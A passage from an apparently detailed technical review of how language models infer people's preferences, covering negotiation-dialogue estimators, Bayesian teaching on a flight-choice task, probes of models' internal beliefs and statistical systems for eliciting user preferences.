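The greater disadvantage is that votes measure how consistently a model answers, which can be very different from how confident it should be. Asked for its best guess about a dialogue that slightly favours one order, a model might reasonably name that order every time, giving a vote share of 100%. If all of Llama 3.3 70B's votes on each dialogue had agreed and it had been right 37.3% of the time, as in the earlier comparison, it would have scored 0.209. With a fixed confidence of 37.3%, it would have scored 0.130.

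The result is therefore weak evidence of what a large model would write if asked for six probabilities. Cui and Lin asked only 8B models for them. The models they used date from 2024, and newer ones might also be better at judging their own uncertainty.

### Updating one utterance at a time

Cui and Lin also built an incremental version that scored only the counterpart's newest utterance and used its previous posterior as the prior. Its performance got worse as the dialogue went on.

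Dividing the estimator's scores by a temperature, which weakens the evidence, lowered its Brier score from 0.230 at a temperature of 1 to 0.223 at 25 and 0.176 at 100, the highest tried. At a high enough temperature, the estimator would ignore the dialogue and score 0.139, so this improvement is not a sign of learning. At every setting, the order it rated most likely was correct on only 12% to 13% of turns, less often than a random guess. Changing the cap on the scores didn't help.

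Updating by Bayes' rule one utterance at a time gives the same posterior as a single update on the entire dialogue, provided the likelihood of each utterance is conditioned on everything said before it. In the sample dialogue, the player who wants food replies to a proposed division with "Yea that seems like an alright trade to me". This reply is evidence about the player's priorities only when read with the offer before it, which was three firewood and two food. A model asked to score the reply on its own against the six possible priority orders can only return noise or a habitual answer.

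A habit is the more damaging of the two because its effect multiplies with each update. If the scorer favours one order by a factor of 1.5 whatever the text, a single reading of the dialogue raises that order's probability from 17% to 23%, and six separate updates raise it to 70%.

The published figures fit this explanation. Cui and Lin also ran a planner with equal probabilities for every order, so a fixed tie-breaking rule must have determined its top order, which was correct on 12.4% of turns. The step-by-step estimator was correct on 12.4% to 12.8% of turns, and the untrained direct estimator on 12.6%. Both estimators may have named the same order almost every time. Cui and Lin do not draw this conclusion, but counting how often each estimator ranked each order first would show whether it is correct.

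### Where the gain comes from

The step-by-step version relies most heavily on Bayes' rule and is among the worst estimators in the test. In the teacher, the language model combines the evidence by reading the full dialogue, and Bayes' rule mainly converts six scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The teacher's success is therefore not evidence that explicit updating over time helps, and the step-by-step version's failure does not show that such updating cannot work, because its likelihoods were poor. The method of Konishi and colleagues also multiplies evidence across rounds, but GPT-4.1 is at least given the chat history when it extracts each signal.

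The short list of hypotheses cannot explain the gain either, because every method in the test chose among the same six orders, including those that did worse than assigning equal probabilities. The short list does let a method score every hypothesis at every turn, which would be impossible with continuous weights.

Cui and Lin credit repeated sampling for the improvement. Their main evidence is that the same tuned model scored 0.163 when it wrote the probabilities directly and 0.085 when it served as the teacher. But the teacher both uses 16 samples and scores the orders instead of writing probabilities, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling. Llama 3.3 70B still scored poorly with repeated sampling alone. Running the teacher with one sample and averaging 16 sets of directly written probabilities would separate the two effects.

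The scorer's tuning is another possible source. Cui and Lin write that the teacher used no ground-truth labels, and they describe the scorer as a model trained on dialogue. But CaSiNo records each player's assigned order along with their words, and the student's input includes its own side's priorities. If the scorer's training examples also included the speaker's priorities, it learned how people with each order talk, which is necessary for estimating a likelihood. It would then have been trained on the central part of the task without ever seeing a label for the counterpart, whereas Llama 3.3 70B had no such training.

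To limit leakage, Cui and Lin fixed the 150 test dialogues in advance and split the corpus by participant, so that the same person's habits of speech would be less likely to appear in both the test dialogues and the rest of the corpus. The corpus has been public since 2021, so the original Llama models could have been trained on it, but Chan and colleagues checked for this in the models they tested and considered it unlikely.

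### Books, hats and balls

Cui and Lin also tried the method on Deal-or-No-Deal, where two people divide books, hats and balls. They used only cases in which the counterpart's three values were all different, which gave 1,695 turns. Here they divided the sum of squared errors by five instead of six, so equal probabilities score 0.167 and the results cannot be compared with those for CaSiNo without adjustment.

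| Method | Brier score | Compared with equal probabilities | Exact order after two utterances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured method, with a few examples | 0.117 | 30% lower | 60% |
| Structured method, items renamed | 0.134 | 20% lower | 51% |
| Structured method, original names | 0.144 | 14% lower | 48% |
| Keyword rules | 0.161 | 4% lower | 24% |
| Equal probabilities | 0.167 | – | 17% |
| Direct probabilities, items renamed | 0.319 | 91% higher | 18% |

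The structured method still beat equal probabilities on the new corpus, but by less than on CaSiNo, even when it had a few examples to learn from. It did better when Cui and Lin renamed the items, which suggests that some of what the scorer had learned was tied to particular words. The direct estimates were little better than giving one randomly chosen order a probability of 1, which would score 0.333.

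Knowing the order of priorities is not enough to determine the score function in Deal-or-No-Deal, because the values are not fixed at 5, 4 and 3 as they are in the campsite dialogues.

### Changing the belief without changing the action

The student writes its probabilities before its action, but replacing them rarely changed the action. Cui and Lin replaced the probabilities and let the student write the rest. The action or its details changed on 1.5% of turns when they inserted complete certainty in the true order, and on 1.8% when they inserted certainty in the wrong order farthest from the truth. Among the turns that changed after the correct belief was inserted, agreement with what the human player had done improved in 5 cases and got worse in 11.

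The student evidently learned to predict the teacher's belief and action from the dialogue, without learning to base the action on the belief. In one test dialogue, it correctly ranked the counterpart's priorities as water, firewood and food, but then rejected a deal that both the human player and the teacher's planner would have accepted. Another student, trained without the probabilities, matched people's decisions to accept deals slightly better, with an F1 score (a measure that balances missed acceptances against false ones) of 0.921 compared with 0.908.

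The connection is built into the teacher, because a planner uses the posterior to value each deal on a menu. Yet the planner scored 0.897 on the same measure with the teacher's posterior and 0.926 with equal probabilities. People's decisions are not always good, so this does not prove that the accurate beliefs made play worse, but it is no evidence that they improved it.

*BEDA* (2025) restricts a model's replies according to estimates of what the other party knows or believes, and it reached better agreements on CaSiNo than strong prompting methods did. Other skills may matter more to a negotiator than estimating preferences well. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that skill at predicting the counterpart's next action was related to negotiation results, while skill at inferring its preferences was not.

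## Flight choices and hidden preference weights

A counterpart in the campsite dialogues could have one of only six preference orders. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) used 624 possible users, each with hidden weights on four features of a flight. The only evidence about a user was which flights they picked. An exact Bayesian estimator predicted the user's pick from new menus 58% of the time after one choice and 81% after five. The best of eight language models went from 45% to 58%, and most of the others barely improved.

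Some of the models' errors came from choosing a flight rather than from inferring the user's preferences. When the models rated the user's preferences and a fixed rule picked the flight, accuracy usually rose but stayed far below the estimator's. Training the models on the estimator's guesses closed most of the gap, and the trained models beat the estimator when real people acted as the users.

### The task and its exact solution

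The task is a simpler version of the flight game of Lin and colleagues, without the free-text requests. In each round, a simulated user and an assistant see three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The assistant recommends one, and the user replies with the flight they prefer. The instructions say that the user's preferences stay the same and that the assistant has to figure them out.

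Each feature is scaled from 0 for its lowest value to 1 for its highest. A user's weight on a feature is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and a negative weight means the user prefers low values. The utility of a flight is the sum of weight × value over the four features, and the user always picks the flight with the highest utility. Four features with five possible weights each give 625 combinations, or 624 without the one in which every weight is 0.

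The estimator starts by giving every profile the same probability. Its likelihood allows no mistakes:

P(choice | profile) = 1 if the chosen flight has the highest utility under that profile, and 0 otherwise

Each choice therefore rules out some profiles, and the rest are equally likely. The estimator averages the weights of the remaining profiles and recommends the best flight under those averages.

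A version with only duration and price has 24 profiles and is small enough to work by hand. Suppose the first menu is:

| Flight | Duration | Price | Scaled values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 h 24 min | $910 | 0.2 and 0.9 |
| 2 | 10 h 15 min | $460 | 0.5 and 0.4 |
| 3 | 18 h 3 min | $190 | 0.9 and 0.1 |

The user picks flight 1. Twelve profiles would have made that choice:

| Weight on duration | Surviving weights on price |
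|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 |
| −0.5 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| 0 | 0.5, 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 1 |
| 1 | 1 |

The averages are −0.29 for duration and 0.54 for price. According to this estimate, the user likes high prices more than short flights. Among these simulated users, a taste for high prices is as common as a taste for low ones, although most people would guess that the user accepts the high price to get the short flight.

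The next menu offers flights of 6 h 21 min for $280, 8 h 18 min for $910, and 16 h 6 min for $640. The estimator recommends the $910 flight, but the user picks the $280 one. Only three profiles fit both choices: −1 and −0.5, −1 and 0, and −0.5 and 0. The averages are now −0.83 and −0.17, so the second choice has reversed the sign of the estimated price weight. No further choice can separate the last two profiles, because they differ only in scale. The full task has 80 such pairs, so choices can distinguish at most 544 kinds of user.

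Qiu and colleagues describe the estimator's accuracy as the best any system could achieve. Averaging the weights maximises the user's expected utility, but to match the user's pick as often as possible, an estimator should recommend the flight that ranks first under the most surviving profiles. The two rules will usually agree, so 81% is probably close to the maximum.

### How far the language models got

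After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the assistant on 100 new menus without feedback. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Assistant | After one choice | After five choices |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian estimator | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
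| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |

Llama 3 70B needed five choices to reach the accuracy the estimator had after one. Five of the eight models gained three points or less from the last four choices.

Changing the set-up did little to improve Gemma 2 9B's score. It scored 39% when the prompt told it to reason step by step, 36% when it received the features as plain numbers, and 37% after 30 rounds instead of five. Its difficulty therefore did not come from reading the descriptions, or simply from having too few rounds to learn from.

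The human figures come from 720 people recruited online, who played the assistant for 48 of the simulated users. The comparison puts them at a slight disadvantage because they made their last recommendation on the fifth menu, after seeing only four choices. Some seem to have assumed that users want to save money. One user cared mostly about leaving early and was indifferent to price, yet on two of three menus most participants recommended the cheapest flight. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes the same tendency in language models.

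That assumption is sensible for real travellers, but it fails in a population where half of those who care about price prefer to pay more. When Qiu and colleagues kept only the profiles that real people had reported for themselves, untrained Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to about 60%. The users with unusual preferences therefore explain much of the low accuracy, but not why it stayed flat as the model received more evidence.

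### Ratings from the model, the choice from a rule

In an appendix to their paper, Qiu and colleagues test direct estimates of the weights. After a round, the model rates the user's preference on each feature from 1, a strong preference for low values, to 5, a strong preference for high ones. For the open models, they used the probability the model gave each digit as its next word. GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro do not expose those probabilities, so these two had to write out a percentage for each rating.

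The ratings from 1 to 5 correspond to the weights from −1 to 1. In the paper's sample answer about price, the percentages are 70, 10, 15, 5 and 0, so the average weight is

0.70 × (−1) + 0.10 × (−0.5) + 0.15 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = −0.725

The four averages then go into the same rule that the Bayesian estimator uses to pick a flight. Asking about each feature separately discards any links between them, such as the one in the worked example, where a preference for long flights remained possible only alongside a preference for high prices. Losing these links doesn't affect the choice of flight, because the rule uses only the average weight on each feature.

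| After five choices | Model names the flight | Rule picks from the ratings | Same flight both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51% | 57% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 42% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 48% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 47% | 32% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 34% | 21% |
| People | 47% | 45% | 42% |

Using the rule raised accuracy by 6 to 11 points for four of the five models. It slightly lowered accuracy for people and for Qwen, whose ratings were no better than guessing.

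Another test on Gemma shows why the rule helps. Qiu and colleagues put the exact estimator's posterior into the prompt in words, so Gemma no longer had to infer the preferences. Its own recommendations were still right only 38% of the time, so it could hardly use the weights to compare three flights. When Gemma rated the preferences it had just read and the rule picked the flight, accuracy was 62%. The rule would have scored 81% with an exact copy of the preferences, so Gemma also lost information when it rated them.

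A model's recommendations can therefore make its estimates look worse than they are. A fairer comparison applies the same rule to the models' ratings and to the Bayesian estimator's weights. The ratings then score 34% to 57% and the estimator's weights score 81%, so most of the gap comes from the estimates. However, the estimator was built with information that the prompt didn't give the models: the list of possible weights, the fact that all profiles are equally common, and the assumption that users never make mistakes.

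Qiu and colleagues judged the ratings by the flights they led to, not by their distance from the true weights. The results therefore don't measure the mean squared error of the estimates, and a model that rated every preference at half its true strength would have lost no accuracy.

### Training on educated guesses

Qiu and colleagues then trained the three smallest models on 6,240 five-round conversations, ten for each user. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the user went on to pick. In the other, it recommended the Bayesian estimator's best guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds. Each cell gives accuracy after five choices, both when the model names the flight and when the rule picks from the model's ratings.

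| Model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% / 48% | 61% / 64% | 76% / 72% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% / 47% | 62% / 66% | 75% / 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% / 34% | 53% / 36% | 68% / 36% |

The models learned more from the Bayesian guesses than from the correct answers. The worked example suggests why. After the first choice, the evidence favoured the $910 flight, but the user took the $280 one. A model trained on the correct answer would learn to say "$280" when nothing it had seen supported that, whereas the Bayesian guess follows from the evidence. A model should in principle learn the same thing from enough correct answers, because on average they reflect the odds, but each one is a noisier example. The student model of Cui and Lin also learned from a Bayesian system's beliefs instead of true labels.

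Training on wrong answers does not help by itself. When Qiu and colleagues replaced 40% of the correct answers with random wrong ones, Gemma reached only 45%. The estimator's assumptions about the population mattered less. Gemma reached 71% when trained on guesses from an estimator whose prior came from Gemma's own expectations, and 66% when the estimator used the opposite prior.

After training on the guesses, Gemma and Llama did slightly better without the rule, so they had also learned the decision step. Qwen learned to recommend flights, but its ratings stayed close to chance. So a poor answer to a question about preferences is weak evidence that a model has not inferred them.

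In a further test, Gemma was trained to write the estimator's most probable profile as ratings, with no training on recommendations. When the rule used Gemma's ratings to choose a flight, it picked the right one 79% of the time, within two points of the exact estimator. When Gemma chose the flight itself, it was right 55% of the time. After training on both ratings and recommendations, it reached 78% by itself and 79% through the rule. A language model can therefore produce weights nearly as good as the structured estimator's, at least for choosing flights, but Gemma needed the estimator's output to learn how.

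The test conversations used new menus but the same 624 profiles, so the models could also have learned what this population is like. Some of the skill carried over to other tasks. Models trained on Bayesian guesses about flights scored 59–66% on hotels, compared with 36–41% before training. On a shopping task with real products, for which no exact estimator exists, they scored 69–73%, compared with 43–59% before training. Training on shopping data itself did better, at 81–84%.

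### Users who do not follow their own weights

Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to act as users. Each person rated their own preferences on the four features, then was told to follow those ratings when choosing a flight from each of five menus. Only about 60% of the choices matched the flight that the ratings implied. Some of the mismatch is probably due to carelessness, and some may arise because five-point ratings and a simple sum don't fully capture a person's taste.

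Every assistant predicted these people less accurately than it had predicted simulated users after training. The exact estimator was no longer the most accurate, and the models trained on its Bayesian guesses outperformed it.

The estimator's likelihood is its obvious weakness, because a single mistake by a user permanently rules out their true profile. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* reports that, with simulated users, the estimator's accuracy after five choices falls from 81% to 68% when one choice is random, and to 42% when three are. In Qiu and colleagues' own test with noisy simulated users, Gemma trained on the estimator's guesses was more accurate than the estimator at every noise level from 10% to 60%.

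A better likelihood would remove much of this weakness. Suppose users pick the flight that fits their weights 60% of the time and each of the other two 20% of the time. A choice then favours the profiles that fit it by only 3 to 1. In the worked example, the twelve profiles that fit the first choice would together have a probability of 75% instead of 100%, so the other profiles would remain possible. Both estimated weights would be half as large.

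The uniform prior is also wrong for people, most of whom prefer cheap flights. If the estimator in the example had considered only users who don't favour long or expensive flights, the first choice would have left three profiles, with average weights of −0.83 and −0.17. The estimator would then have recommended the right flight from the second menu.

Qiu and colleagues take the reversal as evidence that language models are more robust to noise than symbolic models. But they compared trained language models with an estimator that allows no errors and assumes an unrealistic population. An estimator with a softmax likelihood and a prior fitted to travellers might have outperformed the language models, so the reversal is better evidence that misspecification harms performance.

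Untrained models also did well with human users from the start, because the models' background assumptions suited those users, but they did not improve over the rounds. To remove the noise in people's choices, Qiu and colleagues worked out what each person would pick from 100 new menus if they followed their stated ratings exactly. Untrained Gemma was the most accurate at first, but it got worse as it saw more choices, and Gemma trained on the guesses overtook it.

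### Beliefs inside the trained models

A trained model could make accurate recommendations using a learned shortcut, without estimating preference weights. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues looked for weight estimates inside the same models, focusing on Gemma. Gemma's recommendations matched the Bayesian estimator's 84% of the time after training on the estimator's guesses and 69% after training on correct answers. Agreement for untrained Gemma was close to chance.

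The researchers first trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, to reproduce the estimator's probabilities for each weight. They measured the mismatch by KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. Equal probabilities would score between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature. The mismatch was about 0.25 for the model trained on guesses and 0.40 for the one trained on correct answers. Probes on the untrained model did little better than equal probabilities, so the information came mostly from the models' training and not from the probes.

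A network can contain information that it never uses. To test for use, Tsvilodub and colleagues overwrote part of the model's activity with the average activity from conversations in which the user had, for example, a strong taste for long flights. If the model relies on its estimate of that weight, its recommendation should change whenever the same edit would change the Bayesian estimator's recommendation, and otherwise stay the same. The model trained on guesses behaved this way 77% of the time, with the two kinds of case weighted equally. The model trained on correct answers scored 52%, barely above the 50% that a model would score if it never changed its answer. Random edits of the same size had almost no effect.

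Feeding the decoded beliefs into the fixed rule raised agreement with the estimator from 84% to 86% for the model trained on guesses, and from 69% to 78% for the one trained on correct answers. The model trained on correct answers therefore had information about the user that it did not fully use. For the model trained on guesses, the remaining errors came mainly from its beliefs.

The effect of the edits was smaller for Llama and close to chance for Qwen. Yet Qwen's decoded beliefs, passed through the rule, agreed with the estimator 80% of the time. Qwen contained information about the user's weights that asking for ratings did not reveal.

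The trained Gemma doesn't seem to update a posterior after each round as the estimator does. Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked parts of the model's attention, the mechanism that lets it draw on earlier text. Agreement fell from 84% to 56% when the model could only pass a belief from one round to the next, and to 68% when it could gather all the earlier choices at once. Gathering the choices at once therefore seems closer to how the model normally works. BOND's teacher likewise did well by reading the whole dialogue at every turn, while the version that updated one utterance at a time failed.

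### Stated and implicit probabilities

The probabilities that a model writes down can differ from those it assigns to its possible next words. Qiu and colleagues tried both as sources of Gemma's ratings. The rule chose the right flight 48% of the time when it used next-word probabilities and 41% when it used written percentages. GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro may therefore have been at a disadvantage in the main comparison, because they had to write percentages.

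The written answer can also be the better one. In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3.3 70B figures on burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital staff. When a multiple-choice question asked how likely a worker was to have anxiety, the model assigned a probability of 99.96% to the correct answer, 11%. In an open dialogue with the same figures, it began by calling anxiety the most likely condition, but then contradicted this by calculating 10.5% for anxiety and 14.6% for burnout.

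In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' decisions reveal information that their stated probabilities leave out. They gave models descriptions of patients, asked for the probability of a diagnosis, and asked for a decision in a separate conversation. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability made it easier to predict the true diagnosis, so the models had information that their stated probabilities left out. The amount left out was small for the strongest models.

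In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) found a similar difference between strong and weak models. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well, ranking cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. The stated probabilities were fairly good measures of that number. The gap between ratings and recommendations in the flight task may therefore be smaller in newer models, though the unknown in each of these cases had only two possible values, which is much simpler than the flight task's four weights.

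A model can become better calibrated without learning much about the user. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained Llama 3 8B on posteriors from thousands of invented scenarios about sport, health and other subjects, then tested it on the flight data. The model became less overconfident, and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.467 to 0.218. Its accuracy rose only from 37.8% to 39.3%. Its log loss, which penalises low probabilities for the correct flight, fell from 2.91 to 1.25, still worse than the 1.10 it would have scored by giving all three flights equal probabilities.

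The models in Qiu and colleagues' experiment all date from 2024 or 2025, and none was specially trained to reason at length before answering. There seem to be no published results for 2026 reasoning models on the flight task. Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), models sampled four buttons and then had to name the biased one. With extended reasoning, all eight set-ups made good use of extra samples, and their success rate rose by 40 points on average. This was about 29 points more than the gain from ordinary step-by-step prompting, so Gemma's failure to benefit from such a prompt is weak evidence of how a reasoning model would perform. However, Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated hidden quantities in their invented scenarios less accurately than untrained Llama 3 8B.

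## Questions put to users, with a statistical model of the answers

In the flight task, fixed menus limited what the assistant could learn. An assistant that writes its own questions can improve by asking better questions or by drawing better conclusions from the same answers. To separate these gains, an experiment must vary either the questions or the method of drawing conclusions and hold the other fixed.

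The best-known systems of this kind date from 2023 and 2024 and ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They generally did better than the same language models used alone. Newer experiments separate the gain from inferring preferences that users weren't asked about from the gain from choosing better questions, and find that most of the improvement comes from the inference. The advantage over simply prompting a 2026 model looks smaller.

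### How OPEN chooses a question

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) presents OPEN, a system for learning which news articles a person would like to read. GPT-4 handles the language, and a statistical model tracks the preferences.

GPT-4 first lists ten features that an article might have, such as being about science, and ranks them by likely importance. In the statistical model, the user has a hidden weight for each feature, and an article's utility is the sum of each weight times its feature value. The user then chooses between two articles by the softmax rule with β = 1.

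Before the first question, each weight has a bell-curve prior centred on zero, with a wider curve for features that GPT-4 ranked higher. The ranking therefore affects the initial estimate of how strongly the user feels about a topic, but not the estimate of whether they enjoy it.

Each question compares two imaginary articles with two features each, which gives 990 possible questions. OPEN picks the one with the highest expected information gain:

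expected gain = entropy now − (sum of P(answer) × entropy after that answer, over all answers)

Entropy measures uncertainty. It is 0 when one hypothesis is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. Suppose β is 0.05 and an estimator has two equally likely hypotheses about the example party, that its weights are 0.6 and 0.4 or that they are 0.2 and 0.8. If the estimator asked the party to choose between A1B1 and A3B3, the expected gain would be 0, because both hypotheses predict A1B1 with the same confidence. If it asked about A1B3 and A3B1 instead, the party would pick A1B3 73% of the time under the first hypothesis and 5% under the second. Picking A1B3 would raise the probability of the first hypothesis to 94%, and picking A3B1 would lower it to 22%. The expected gain from this question is 0.41 bits.

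A question can have an unpredictable answer and still reveal little. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game of guessing a famous person. Nobody could predict whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal, even knowing who the person is, so the answer would reveal almost nothing about their identity. Asking whether the person is European splits the candidates well and gets a clear answer.

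Once OPEN has chosen a comparison, GPT-4 turns it into an ordinary question and invents two articles as examples. After the user answers, OPEN updates the weights using Bayes' rule. The exact calculation is intractable, so OPEN approximates it with a sample of possible weight profiles. It gives more influence to the profiles that made the user's answer likely, fits a bell curve to the result and draws a new sample from it.

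### Testing the questions and the predictions separately

Handa and colleagues recruited about 40 people online for each version of the system. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose between two *New York Times* articles in each of 15 pairs, based on the headlines and opening lines. The system had to predict these choices. The participants' real weights were unknown, so the study could not measure errors in the system's estimates of them.

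The score was the gain in accuracy over the level before the first answer, summed over time, so a system that learned early scored higher than one that reached the same accuracy late. Handa and colleagues plot the scores without giving exact values, but the plot clearly shows which systems scored higher in the main comparisons.

With OPEN's questions, the statistical model predicted choices better than GPT-4 did from the conversation, which suggests that the model is better at inferring preferences. OPEN's questions also appear to be better, since the statistical model predicted choices better with them than with comparisons that GPT-4 wrote using the same ten features.

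The first result is weaker than it looks because the score measures only improvement. The statistical model's prior is symmetrical around zero, so its initial predictions are no better than chance. GPT-4 may start with some information about which articles tend to be popular, which would raise its initial accuracy and leave less room to improve. Comparing final accuracy would avoid this problem.

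GPT-4 made much better predictions from answers to its own open-ended questions than from either kind of comparison, though it still scored below the full version of OPEN. OPEN's carefully chosen comparisons were therefore not the best questions for every predictor. Its statistical model could not use answers to open-ended questions.

The study came closest to testing a statistical model alone when it removed GPT-4's wording and showed participants the raw feature lists. Participants had to work out what each comparison meant. Predictions became significantly worse, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused". But GPT-4 had still supplied the features, so this result shows the value of clear wording, not the full value of adding a language model.

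Handa and colleagues also asked participants to rank the ten features. Weights computed from these rankings, with either of two fixed formulas, predicted choices less well than the weights OPEN learned. OPEN's predictions also got worse when only the order of its weights was kept. The sizes of the weights evidently mattered for choices between articles with several features, and people could not supply those sizes by ranking.

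### Three other divisions of labour

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduces GATE (generative active task elicitation), a method in which GPT-4 both chooses the questions and infers the user's preferences from the answers. *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) uses GPT-4's judgements to calculate which question would be most informative. *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) presents PEBOL, a system that keeps a separate probability distribution for how much the user would like each item.

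| System | What chooses the question | What interprets the answers | Truth | Gain it can isolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | Expected information gain | Bayesian weight model | Choices between articles | Questions and inference, separately |
| GATE | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Yes-or-no judgements | Better evidence |
| Piriyakulkij and colleagues | Expected entropy, among GPT-4's suggestions | GPT-4's consistency scores | One target product | Better questions |
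| PEBOL | Beliefs about items, then GPT-3.5 | Text-entailment scores | One target item | Neither, in its main comparison |

In GATE, 388 participants spent five minutes specifying what they wanted in one of three areas: article recommendations, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a program should accept. GPT-4 then estimated the probability that each participant would answer "yes" to each new case. Li and colleagues measured how much probability GPT-4 assigned to the participant's actual answer.

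GPT-4's questions gave better results than a paragraph written by the participant in 7 of 10 comparisons when the score rewarded learning early, and in 6 of 10 when it did not. Its yes-or-no questions beat the written paragraphs in all three areas, though the difference was not significant for the moral questions. Because GPT-4 made all the predictions, these differences came from the evidence it received. The study did not test whether a statistical model would have used that evidence better.

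It found that people can be wrong about their own preferences. One participant wrote that email addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". On average, predictions about email addresses were slightly worse with the participants' written paragraphs than with no information about the participant.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues simulated a shopper who wants one of ten similar products. GPT-4 scores each product 1 if its description is consistent with the shopper's answer and 0 if not. The program rules out any product that has scored 0 and treats the rest as equally likely. GPT-4 generates eight yes-or-no questions at a time, and the program selects the one expected to leave the least entropy over the products. Identifying one product in ten takes 3.3 bits, and a yes-or-no answer gives at most one, so no strategy can guarantee success in fewer than four questions.

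Over 150 tasks, the program did better after three questions than two prompted versions of GPT-4 did after four. All three methods used the same rule to pick a product from the answers, so the gain came entirely from the questions. That rule probably worked better in the simulation than it would with real shoppers, because GPT-4 both played the shopper and judged which answers were consistent. One unexpected answer from a real shopper could permanently rule out the right product. A mistaken choice has a similar effect on the exact estimator in the flight task.

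PEBOL is more forgiving. For each item it keeps two counts, α and β, which both start at 1. Suppose the user says yes to films with patriotic themes. A small language model estimates the probability w that a film's description implies such themes. PEBOL adds w to α and 1 − w to β, and the film's estimated utility is

α ÷ (α + β)

The estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.63 for a film with w = 0.9 and falls to 0.40 for one with w = 0.2. PEBOL then picks an item that is promising, uncertain or both, and GPT-3.5 writes a question about one of the item's features. OPEN seeks information about every weight, whereas PEBOL can focus on finding the best item.

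Austin and colleagues simulated 100 users in each of three datasets. Each user liked one item out of 100. They measured the mean reciprocal rank, which averages a score of 1 if the item the user liked is first in the list of recommendations, 1/2 if it is second and so on, and 0 if it is outside the top ten. Random lists would average 0.03.

| After ten questions | PEBOL | GPT-3.5 alone | Gemini Pro alone |
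|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Films | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Recipes | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

PEBOL also used GPT-3.5 to write its questions, so GPT-3.5 is the closest comparison. Gemini Pro nearly matched PEBOL on films and recipes without a statistical model. On restaurants, every version of PEBOL that used the entailment probabilities still outperformed both language models when half the users' answers were random.

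PEBOL changed both the questions and the inference, so it is unclear from these scores which change helped. Avoiding repetition seems to have mattered a great deal. The restaurant score fell from 0.27 to 0.16 when Austin and colleagues removed the list of already-covered features from the question-writing prompt. The scores for different ways of picking the next item overlapped considerably. PEBOL produces numerical utilities, but the study checked only where they ranked one target item.

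### What newer experiments add

Choudhury and colleagues studied why language models have trouble updating their beliefs during a conversation. They found that GPT-4o often suggested hypotheses that contradicted earlier answers and became overconfident early, and that both problems got worse as the conversation grew longer. Their system therefore has the model generate varied hypotheses, checks each one against every previous answer and discards those that don't fit. It assigns equal probability to the rest and uses expected information gain to choose the next question.

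This raised the success rate in games of 20 Questions by an average of 37.4 percentage points over direct prompting. The correct answer was again a single target, and the main comparison changed both the questions and the inference. Choudhury and colleagues also report better film recommendations, including when the simulated user ran on a different model from the one asking the questions.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the two gains more clearly. Each simulated user has ratings on criteria for an assistant's answers, such as how formal or detailed they should be. Only two to four of the criteria matter to a typical user. The paper's system, CAPE, learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to go together, then asks about five of 15 criteria and infers the rest.

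GPT-4.1 then writes an answer based on the estimated profile, and a model grades how well it suits the user. On this scale, an answer written without any information about preferences scores 0%, and one written from the true profile scores 100%. CAPE averaged 80.8% across four kinds of question. A baseline that asked nothing and assumed every user was average scored about 75.5%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.5% after being trained by trial and error to ask questions, and between 18% and 31% with prompting alone.

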